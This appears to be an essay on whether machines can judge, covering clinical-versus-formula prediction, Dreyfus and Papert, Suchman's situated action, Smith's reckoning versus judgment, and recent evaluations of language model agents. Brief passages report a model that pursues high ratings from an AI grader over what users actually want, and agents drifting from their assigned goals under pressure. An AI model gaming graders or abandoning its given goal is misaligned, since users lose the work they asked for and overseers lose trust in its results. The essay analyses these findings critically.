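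Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, had started this debate with a book in 1954. He reviewed about twenty comparisons and found that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of 136 studies. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Neither had a clear advantage in many of the studies, but a formula that only matches an expert may still be cheaper.

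The formulas are often very simple. Suppose a parole officer has to rank three prisoners by their risk of reoffending. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. This one has two cues, earlier convictions and years in steady work:

risk = (2 × convictions) − (1 × years in work)

| Prisoner | Convictions | Years in work | Risk score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
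| Adams | 1 | 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Brown | 4 | 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Clark | 2 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The model ranks Brown as the greatest risk, then Clark, then Adams.

A statistician would normally get the weights from records of who reoffended, but in 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg got them from the experts. He had the verdicts of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used test results to judge whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic. He built a model of each psychologist by finding the weights that best reproduced that person's verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the patients' actual diagnoses and 0 is no relation, the psychologists averaged 0.28 and the models averaged 0.31.

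The gain is small and is explained by noise in human decisions, which also partly explained why a model trained on judges' release decisions did better than the judges. Suppose the parole officer usually gives convictions twice the weight of work, so the model above fits her. On Friday afternoon Clark irritates her, and she ranks him above Brown. The model ranks Brown first, as she would have on Monday, because it applies her usual weights regardless of her mood.

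Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in 1979 that the exact weights often hardly matter. In the table, equal weights give the same ranking as before. On Goldberg's data, a model with equal weights scored 0.34, better than both the psychologists and the models of them. Dawes also described a study that predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Dawes thought the skill lay in choosing the right cues, and that one then only had to add them.

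### What a successful formula leaves open

A formula that predicts an expert's verdicts need not be one the expert uses, just as a cyclist need not use the equation that describes her path. Dawes's results make it harder to say which formula, if any, the expert uses. Weights of two to one and of one to one give the same ranking of the three prisoners, so we cannot tell from the officer's ranking which weights she is using, or whether she is using either. Paul Hoffman, a psychologist who introduced such models, warned in 1960 that a model may fit a clinician's judgments without describing how the clinician reached them.

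People also supply much of what goes into the formula. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings as part of the information to be combined. If one cue is how remorseful a prisoner seems, on a scale from 1 to 5, the officer needs all her tacit knowledge to give him a 4, and the formula only adds that rating to the other cues. Dawes accepted this, and thought people were good at noticing and recording what matters but bad at combining it. The 136 studies are strong evidence about how well people combine information, but much weaker evidence against Polanyi.

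Meehl himself described a case in which somebody should overrule the formula. The formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Like the death of the jockey's mother, the broken leg is a relevant fact that nobody thought to include. Dreyfus is right that people can spot such facts, but they also see exceptions where there are none. Clinicians who could consider anything they noticed still did worse on average than formulas that used only a fixed set of facts.

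These studies also have the same limit as the tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges, because somebody has to choose the standard first. Here the standard may be a diagnosis or a new conviction within two years. A parole board may also care about the victim, or about whether a prisoner has served longer than others did for the same crime. Even a perfect prediction of reconviction would not determine how much weight the board should give these concerns.

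For some decisions, no later event can show who was right. Examples are whether the pushchair at the park gate was a vehicle and whether three years was the right sentence for the burglar. A researcher can fit a formula to the sentences judges have passed, but its accuracy then measures only how closely it agrees with the judges. Prediction research is a good test of one kind of judgment, applying a category to a person when the facts eventually show who was right. It does not test how well anyone has judged whether a goal is worth pursuing, and it has no bearing on who should answer for the decision.

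### Papert's attack

Papert argued that Dreyfus knew too little about programming to say what programs could not do. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert later arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. But he had also argued that digital computers were close to the limit of what they could do, and his loss was evidence against that claim. The loss did not refute his account of human skill, because the program won by searching through moves.

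Papert also accused Dreyfus of two fallacies. One, the "superhuman human" fallacy, is to demand of a machine what no person can do either. Dreyfus complained that a program which ignored some facts about a race would sometimes miss one that mattered, but human gamblers miss such facts too. This weakens Dreyfus's first line of argument, because skilled people respond to only some of the facts that matter, some of the time, and a program would only have to do as well as they do.

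The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of any. Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of a word depends on its context, and that the context depends on the meanings of the words, so a program would go round in a circle. Papert replied with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other here too. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1.

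This is a good answer to the third and fourth lines, which assume that a program must identify the situation before it can interpret the facts in it. A program might do both at once. But whoever writes the equations has already decided that x and y are the unknowns. In 1968 nobody knew how to write a program that would notice, without a hint from its programmer, that the obituaries contained something relevant to a horse race.

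McCarthy thought researchers should treat such difficulties as challenges. His *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* discusses a cricket match in which one side had an extra man on the field and nobody noticed until much later. The rule book did not cover this, so the referee had to consider what was fair, how the players and spectators would see it, how to keep the game going and how to protect the officials' authority. McCarthy agreed that a longer rule book was not the solution. He hoped researchers would find a way to express common sense in formal logic, though he admitted they might not.

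He also said that anyone who wants to show that something is impossible has to prove a theorem. That is a fair demand of the sixth line of Dreyfus's argument, a claim about what programs cannot do. It is too much to ask of someone who only doubts that a research approach will succeed, and efforts to write out common sense by hand did go slowly for decades. More usefully, McCarthy asked critics to name the easiest task they thought computers could not do. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had done so, with sentences such as the one about the box and the pen.

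### Skill without written rules

Language models now interpret such sentences routinely, but not by the methods that McCarthy or Simon had in mind. To illustrate the difference, suppose a very simple network classifies "pen" as either a playpen or something to write with. Each nearby word changes a score, and a positive total means a playpen. "Toy" adds 3, "box" adds 1 and "ink" subtracts 4. In the story about the toy box, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, so the network outputs "playpen".

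Training, not a programmer, sets these weights. A larger network has further layers, in which one word can alter the effect of another, so that "box" may count the other way if "spy" is nearby. All the words affect the result together. The network does not first identify the situation and then look up which facts matter in it. The third line of Dreyfus's argument is about programs that select facts by rule, so it does not apply to such a network.

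Dreyfus had seen this possibility in 1972, when he wrote that a programmer might give a computer a few initial reflexes, like a baby's response to smiles, and let it learn the rest. He thought this "might be a way out", though nobody in artificial intelligence was working on it, and it did not explain how a child gets from fixed reflexes to an understanding of context. Papert was more dismissive. Training a network usually starts from random weights, but he thought it romantic to expect intelligence to emerge from machines that were "randomly connected, self-organizing". He believed it came from knowledge and definable operations on that knowledge.

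Chess shows how far the new programs departed from both men's expectations. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, a leading program whose scoring formula people had written and tuned by hand, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions each second. Like de Groot's masters, it concentrated on better moves. But it still examined tens of thousands of positions a second, using a search procedure that its programmers had written.

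Trained networks support Dreyfus's view that skill does not have to consist of rules an expert could state. But these networks run on digital chips, and in 1965 he said that major progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing model. A defender could cite his later remark that a digital computer can simulate a device without processing information as the device does. The chip would then follow rules while the network it simulates does not. This defence preserves his theory of skill, but leaves the theory too weak to justify the title of his book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

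Neural networks support Turing's position, because a network can behave with great skill although nobody can state the rules it follows. They support Simon's less, because although he was right that judgment depends largely on recognition, he had expected to explain recognition with heuristics that a psychologist could write down. The doubt about Goldberg's models also applies to a network that reproduces a judge's rulings, since matching the rulings does not show that the network reached them in the same way as the judge's brain.

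Dreyfus and his brother changed their objection when networks became popular in the 1980s. They argued in 1988 that any network will extend its training to new cases somehow, but that the results may seem sensible to people only if the network has a brain, a body and needs much like ours. Suppose engineers train the park gate on thousands of pictures of cars and pushchairs, and a horse-drawn hearse arrives for a funeral in the park chapel. The gate will either open or stay shut, but a park keeper would see at once that this was a funeral and that turning it away would be cruel. The brothers doubted that a network could learn to see this from examples alone. People can test this doubt, unlike the regress argument, by giving a network cases that differ from those in its training.

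## Plans and situated action

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people decide what to do largely by looking at the situation in front of them, even when they have a plan. They act much like a park keeper who has no plan for hearses and sees one at the gate. The book grew out of her doctoral thesis, and Dreyfus was on the committee.

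In the thesis version of *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) contrasts two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course before he sails and spends the voyage keeping to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, sets off with only a destination. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman thought that artificial intelligence researchers had taken the European as their model of all purposeful action, but that even people with charts really act like the Trukese.

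She called the researchers' view the planning model. In this model, a person starts with a goal, works out a sequence of actions to reach it, and then carries them out. The American psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram wrote in 1960 that a plan is, for an organism, "essentially the same as a program for a computer."

Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute used the model to build Shakey, a robot that moved objects from room to room. One program found a sequence of moves by means–ends analysis. A second program kept track of the plan, but treated each move as successful by default. It added a small margin of error to the robot's estimated position after each move, and used a camera to check the real position only once the total margin had grown large.

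### Closing the wrong cover

Suchman studied a large photocopier that new users found too complicated. She first spent about twenty hours watching people in offices try to use it, and was as confused as they were. For her thesis, she then filmed people using the same machine with a computerised help system attached.

The user first answered questions on a screen about the originals and the copies they wanted. The system used the answers to select a plan, then displayed its instructions a few at a time. It had no camera or microphone, only sensors that registered changes such as a cover being opened. After each change, the system started at the last step of the plan and worked backwards until it found a condition that did not yet hold, then displayed the instruction for that condition. This could work very well. When two users repeated a job with their page already on the glass and the cover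 closed, the system skipped those steps and displayed the instruction to press Start.

Everyone Suchman filmed was using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because partners tell each other what they think is going on. She arranged the record in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reason for displaying it. Only the two middle columns recorded what was available to both the users and the machine.

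One pair wanted two-sided copies of a journal. They first had to copy its pages one at a time with a hinged part of the copier called the Bound Document Aid.

| What the pair did | What the sensors registered | What the screen showed next |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the aid | Aid open | Put the page on the glass and slide the document cover to the left |
| Pushed the whole aid down, thinking it was the cover | Aid closed | Pull the latch and raise the aid |
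| Read this, and one said that they already had | Nothing | The same instruction |
| Raised the aid again | Aid open | Put the page on the glass and slide the document cover to the left |
| Found a smaller cover inside the aid and closed it | Cover closed | Press the Start button |

The designer had a sensible reason for the second display. A user can't copy a bound document with the aid closed, so anyone who has closed it needs to know how to open it. But the pair saw the screen change after they acted, and took this as a sign that they had done the right thing. One of them was puzzled, because she had "just banged it down" and hadn't slid anything to the left.

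A human teacher would rarely repeat an instruction word for word after a mistake like this. She would rephrase it or point at the cover. Users therefore had no experience of a teacher who went back a step, and they looked for other explanations. Another pair in the same loop decided that the machine should continue by itself. When it didn't, they concluded that their page was in the wrong place on the glass.

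Sometimes nothing on the screen suggested a mistake. Two users who wanted four copies of a document put only its first page in the feeder. The machine made four copies of that page, and the screen showed that the job was complete. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have realised what had gone wrong, but the sensors detected only that there was paper in the feeder.

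Suchman did not measure how often such systems fail, and she chose jobs she knew gave new users trouble. The copier's worst limitation was a lack of information, which engineers can partly remedy. A current language model with a camera and a microphone might well have noticed that the pair were closing the wrong part.

More generally, she found that the users were not carrying out the machine's plan even when things went well. They had to work out what the plan meant, often by acting. One pair understood the instruction to pull a latch only after they had pushed on it and the aid had started to open.

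### Running the rapids

Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. In her 1987 book she gave the example of someone who plans a route through rapids before canoeing them. Once in the rapids, she wrote, you "effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. Buteau, in *lessons from lucy suchman*, quotes the other half of the passage, where Suchman says the plan serves to "orient you" so that you can use those skills well.

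The planning model contains several claims, and Suchman's argument affects them differently:

1. A person has a goal before acting.
2. The person also has a plan for reaching it before acting.
3. The plan causes each step of the action.
4. Other people understand the action by working out the plan behind it.

She accepts that the second claim is sometimes true, since the canoeist has a plan. She denies the third because no plan specifies how to respond to each wave. She denies the fourth because the same words or movements can serve many plans. For example, one secretary asks another, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. Saying afterwards that the second secretary recognised a plan does not explain how she did it.

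Suchman also doubts that the first claim holds generally. Following the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, she observes that people often find out what they want only when they come across it, and then say they wanted it "all along". This is close to Dewey's view that people revise their ends as they learn about the means. Suchman also draws on George Herbert Mead, Dewey's fellow pragmatist and colleague.

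Her case against the third claim is convincing about the details of an action, but it does not show that plans have no effect. A canoeist who has decided to keep left enters the rapids on the left, and that affects every later stroke. Her opening example also counts against denying the first claim in general, because the Trukese navigator knows which island he wants to reach before he leaves.

### A penguin without a plan

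In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT, built Pengi, a program that seemed to show how much an agent could do without planning. It played Pengo, a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. Pengi stored neither a plan nor a map of the maze. It had rules such as "when you are being chased, run away", and it described objects by their part in the action. For example, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" could refer to one bee now and another a second later.

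Suppose a bee enters the penguin's corridor. The rule about being chased applies, so the penguin runs. When it turns a corner, a block comes between it and the bee. A rule about kicking blocks now applies instead, so the penguin kicks the block and kills the bee. The program contains no intention to lure the bee round the corner and kill it, though a spectator might say the penguin had done so deliberately.

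Agre and Chapman wrote that everyday life is also "a continual improvisation", in which people decide what to do now based on how things are now. They accepted that people sometimes plan. According to an essay on Chapman's website, Meaningness, people need a schedule only when they have too many things to do, and need theories about schedules only when the schedule fails too.

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores, made the related point that people notice tools mainly when they break down. Someone driving round a bend thinks about the road, not the steering wheel, and someone sending an email notices the mailbox server when an unexpected message mentions it. Winograd and Flores advised designers to prepare for such breakdowns instead of trying to make computers resemble people. They also objected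 to describing a manager as someone who chooses from a set of alternatives, because an observer must divide up the situation before any alternatives can be listed.

### Vera and Simon's reply

Simon, whose General Problem Solver was an early example of what Suchman criticised, replied to these writers in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon 1993), written with the psychologist Alonso Vera. They argued that situated behaviour is still symbol processing. By a symbol they meant a pattern that a system can store, compare with other patterns and use to stand for something. An experienced driver follows a rule such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The driver's brain has to turn the image on the retina into a symbol for a left-hand curve, and turn another symbol into arm movements. The driver is unaware of most of this, but that does not show that it isn't happening.

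They said the same about Pengi, arguing that "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is a symbol even though it stands for different bees at different times, just as "she" stands for different women. They also pointed out that Pengi needed rules for every possible state of the game, and that everything it had to deal with was visible on the screen. Someone shopping for a week's meals, by contrast, has to think about a kitchen that is out of sight.

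They replied to the canoe example by arguing that Suchman had misunderstood plans. Most plans, they wrote, are strategies that use current information to determine each action, not fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for running rapids includes ways to recover if the canoe drifts off course, and a canoeist who expected to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out.

The point about symbols doesn't answer Suchman. Vera and Simon define a symbol system so broadly that almost any computer program that responds to its surroundings is one, so Pengi can be one without having a plan. They themselves said that people often act without planning. Their point about strategies is better, but it depends on a broader meaning of "plan". Suchman meant something like what the canoeist says on the bank. If a plan also includes everything the canoeist has learned about handling a canoe, it may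 well determine each stroke, but then nobody could state it before setting off.

Suchman replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). In a later statement, quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she says that people certainly make plans and refer to them, but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there". People have to apply it to the circumstances they meet. Vera and Simon would say that people do this with further stored rules. This is Kant's regress again, and as with the park gate, a mechanism could end it without looking up another rule.

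William Clancey's *Situated Action* (1993), a response to Vera and Simon's paper of the same main title, separated two questions that they had treated as one. Clancey did not deny that researchers can describe a driver's behaviour with symbols and rules, but he denied that what happens in the driver's brain is similar in kind to the symbols that people write down. Vera and Simon's working programs are good evidence that such descriptions succeed, but much weaker evidence about the brain.

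### The shopper and the detective

Whatever one decides about symbols, someone who says that an agent acted to reach a goal may still be either naming a cause of the action or only summing it up afterwards. An example in Suchman's thesis, originally from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, helps to distinguish the two. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. When they leave, their lists are identical.

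Suppose the man actually took pork chops, and the detective wrote "bacon" by mistake. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word, but the man cannot correct his by changing the shopping list, because his wife would still have no bacon. If his wife had written "ham", he would have looked for ham, but nothing the detective wrote could have changed what was in the trolley.

A goal is a cause if it guides action the way the shopper's list guides what the shopper buys. The canoeist's goal does this, because someone who wanted to land on the other bank would paddle differently in the same water. The Trukese navigator's goal does too. Pengi's goal of killing bees does not, at least in the invented passage of play, because the program has no separate goal to change. A programmer who wanted the penguin only to avoid bees would have to rewrite the rules. A person who wanders through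 a town, finds a quiet square and says "this is what I was looking for" may be describing what they found, as the detective's list records what the shopper bought.

Suchman was therefore right about some actions but not about action in general. Even a goal that causes an action may explain only part of it. The pair at the copier kept trying because they wanted copies of a journal, but that doesn't explain why they pushed down the whole aid. To understand that, one has to know what they thought "cover" referred to.

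### Agents in a loop

Language models now operate computers as agents. A model receives a written task and a screenshot, and produces an action such as a click. It then receives a new screenshot and produces the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It may also write a plan and revise it along the way.

Such an agent has features that both sides in the dispute emphasised. It has an explicit goal in symbols, as Vera and Simon expected. But each action depends on the latest screen, and a written plan is just more text in the model's input, so the plan is a resource in Suchman's sense. The task passes the shopping-list test, since a different task on the same screen leads to different clicks, though the task may have little influence on some steps.

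*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps that computer-use agents took, whereas most earlier tests had checked only the finished result, such as a file. Its 305 tasks had an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which an agent had to complete in order. For each step in recorded runs, people marked which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Some subgoals were impossible, for example because a menu lacked an option the task called for. The most successful of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.8, completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks.

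The researchers also asked models to mark recorded runs in the same way. They gave the rarer verdict, "not feasible", as much weight in the scoring as the common one, and a score of 100 meant perfect agreement with the human labels. The best-scoring model overall, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 97.0 for identifying which subgoal a step was aimed at, close to a second human's 98.4. On feasibility it scored only 61.9, against the human's 91.6.

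More reasoning made this model worse at judging feasibility. With no reasoning, it called 9.7% of the cases infeasible and scored 67.5. At the highest setting, it called only 5.1% infeasible, compared with the human figure of 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, because an option that seems to be missing may turn up in a submenu. Human reviewers faced the same difficulty, but they agreed with one another far more than the model agreed with them.

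Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on an impossible subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Wang and colleagues take the low figure to mean that Opus 5 quickly recognises what cannot be done. But Opus 5 also gave up after an average of 10.5 steps on feasible subgoals it failed to complete, so it may give up early on anything difficult. Eleven of the 14 models spent longer on impossible subgoals than on feasible ones they failed to complete. The two kinds of subgoal may differ in other ways, but these figures do not suggest that most agents could tell them apart.

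Suchman would probably have objected to the method. She warned that researchers who decide in advance what counts as an action will find the structure they assumed. In this case, a language model divided each task into subgoals, and people checked the division before they marked the steps. A step that serves none of these subgoals might still be useful, as looking around an unfamiliar program can be.

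However, it is hard to explain every such step this way. In one run, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal, yet it completed all the subgoals. One run cannot show how common this is, but it does show that an agent can reach a goal even when the goal does not determine every step, as a person may wander off in the middle of a job and come back to it.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues tested more directly whether agents keep their goals. They gave each agent a goal in its starting instructions, then exposed it to pressure towards a competing one. The best agent, which used the now superseded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, in the hardest setting. But all the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a tendency to continue existing patterns,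 which grew as the text got longer. An agent that continues the pattern of its past actions is treating a record of what it did, like the detective's list, as a guide to what it should do, like the shopper's.

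## Whether language models judge or only calculate

An agent that starts repeating its past actions has stopped checking them against its task. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who had worked at the same Xerox research centre as Suchman, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019) that all existing AI had a deeper fault of this kind. It processed representations of the world, he wrote, without ever checking whether they fit the world.

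### Smith's conditions for judgment

Hobbes called all reasoning "reckoning". Smith used the word only for computers' skill at calculation, which he contrasted with judgment. When a shop till shows 40, the shopkeeper takes this as the price of a coat, but nothing in the till distinguishes coats from potatoes. In Smith's terms, both the till and a program that recognises pictures of coats are reckoning.

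Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quote his account of judgment at length. It has three main conditions:

1. The system answers to the world. It knows that its representations can be wrong, and where they conflict with the world, it gives way to the world. Smith calls this deference.
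2. The system is committed. It treats itself as bound by the things it thinks about and does not let a mismatch pass.
3. Something is at stake for the system. The difference between right and wrong has to matter to it, and not only to the people who use it.

Smith illustrates the first condition with a computer that has to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. A trickster swaps the stick just before the computer starts copying, so the file goes to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer could not even represent the mistake, because it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick that was there before.

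Smith dedicated the book to the American philosopher John Haugeland, whom Maya Krishnan (2020), in the Oxonian Review, describes as Smith's main partner in the argument. Haugeland had written in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He also used chess to explain commitment. A player who sees a rook move diagonally insists that something has gone wrong, because a piece that could move that way would not be a rook. Haugeland thought people grasp objects only if they are ready to reject impossible appearances in this way.

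Smith's claim was only about present machines. He expected people to live alongside intelligent artificial creatures, but he thought that no approach to AI so far, including neural networks, would produce them. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgment, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would expect nothing more from human thought. Horkheimer and Anders had this second worry before him.

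### Evidence for each condition

Deference is the easiest condition to test. The computer cannot detect the swapped stick while copying, but neither could a person who was looking away. The difference would appear afterwards, when a person who heard about the trickster would say that the file was on the wrong stick and try to get it back. An engineer could test an agent the same way, by telling it about the swap after it had finished and seeing whether it still treated the job as done.

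A harder test would give the agent a task on which it could score well without doing good work. The score only represents good work, so an agent that answered to the world would still do the work well, even if that lowered its score. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his overall impression, not the result of a controlled test, but if he is right, the model fails Smith's first condition in the way Smith would have expected.

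ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, provides evidence on the other side. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier Astra model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules in its own shorthand. A player with the wrong rules gets stuck, so a model that finishes such games has presumably been correcting its understanding of them to fit what happens on the screen. This is deference within a game, where mistakes soon show up on the screen.

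Commitment can mean keeping to a verdict unless one gets a reason to change it. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, offers a way to measure this. If two texts differ only in ways that make no logical difference, a model should give almost the same probabilities to whatever might come next. He measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, p and q, by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

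V = ½ × Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Suppose a model compares two research proposals and gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better. When it reads the same proposals in the opposite order, it gives A a 45% chance. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.55|) = 0.25. It would be 0 if the model gave the same probabilities in both orders.

The research on safety proposals described below found shifts this large. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also surveys studies in which models gave contradictory moral verdicts on reworded or translated versions of the same question. Most of the models it covers are now old. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, so by this measure both people and models are committed to some degree.

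Commitment can also depend on one's position. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust. He concludes that no behaviour, however capable, could show that a model meets this condition, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. This is a good account of answering for a decision, but it makes commitment resemble holding office, which a person can gain or lose without judging any better or worse.

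Evidence that something is at stake for a machine is harder to identify. A model's statements about its own concerns are poor evidence, because it learned to talk from people who had concerns. Mitchell thinks that chatbots talk about their desires but have no self for which anything could be at stake. Behaviour is better evidence, but it may have other explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the model makes sensible assumptions about routine matters and waits for the user's answer on consequential ones. If so, it adjusts its caution to what the user could lose, but so would a nurse who double-checked dangerous doses only because the hospital required it.

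Moreover, courts remove judges who have a stake in a case. Smith allows for this by calling judgment dispassionate. On his view, a good judge cares about getting the case right, not about who wins. Her concern benefits the parties mainly by making her thorough, and a system might be just as thorough without any concern. Testing can show whether it would remain so in cases nobody had foreseen.

### Seven fault lines

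Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide judgment into seven stages and argue that people and language models differ at each one.

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
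| Experience | Draw on memories and an intuitive grasp of things and minds | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about cause and effect | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Express what they care about and bear the consequences | Predict likely words and bear no consequences |

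The paper is a perspective article with no new experiments. Of its seven claims, those about what models can do have become less plausible. It is hard to say that a model relies only on correlations in text when it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and uses them to win in fewer moves than most people. The claim about metacognition is also too strong, because a model that must produce words can still say "I don't know" or ask a question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such words do not come from any internal signal of confidence. Fenoglio shares their doubts about machine judgment, but cites experiments in which models could estimate to some extent what they knew, and one by Jack Lindsey which found that models had a limited and very unreliable ability to report on their internal states.

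The claims about experience, motivation and value are closer to Weizenbaum's argument from upbringing. They describe what a model is and how it came about, so a better score would not refute them. They also do not show that the model's verdicts are bad.

Højer, like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the present state and on chance. Højer infers from this that models do not reason, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues infer that they merely wander through likely sequences of words. But the "state" is all the text available to the model, including any notes it has written while working on the problem. Any mechanism with limited memory and an element of chance fits the description. A human brain may fit it too, so the description cannot show that models lack something people have.

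*The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, reports an experiment on these differences. Six models rated the reliability of news sites, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional rating organisations. In a second part, models and people without training followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking at a site's content and justifying a verdict. The models' ratings largely agreed with the organisations', but models and people relied on different criteria, and the models seemed to depend more on associations between words.

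Different criteria alone do not show that one side is not judging, since two newspaper editors may also look for different things. The difference matters if it leads to different mistakes. A site that invents its stories but imitates the sober style of a news agency would deceive a reader who relied on style. A test using such sites and reliable but badly written ones would be much more informative than a measure of overall agreement.

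Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. They say it persists even if a system is always accurate, because users receive a finished answer and never weigh the evidence themselves. This is a reasonable worry about users, and close to what Horkheimer feared, but it does not bear on whether the model has judged. Someone who believes whatever a reliable doctor says also never weighs the evidence, even though the doctor may have judged it.

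### Choosing between research proposals

Professional raters assess news sites, but in some work even the experts have no agreed answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, scoring its proposals alone before discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

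Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. Other models agreed as little as about 41% of the time.

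A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92)), so it would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored at the very top of this range, and every other model scored inside it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs.

In a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models had not. A team member accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The 77% also comes from pairs of proposals that the team selected for confident and widely separated scores, so it greatly overstates how well researchers agree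 on proposals in general.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the researchers' disagreements to one person misreading the text, 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. An experiment might settle a disagreement about whether a technique works, but not one about how much novelty is worth.

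When both proposals answered the same question, the models tended to prefer the one that answered it more closely, despite instructions not to concentrate on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on a sample of only 18 pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Swapping the positions of the two proposals also changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

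Horkheimer would have recognised the first of these mistakes. The models rated each proposal as a means to the end stated in the question, while the researchers had to decide which research was worth doing. But if removing a paragraph from the prompt largely corrects the mistake, it looks more like a habit from training than an inability to look beyond a given end.

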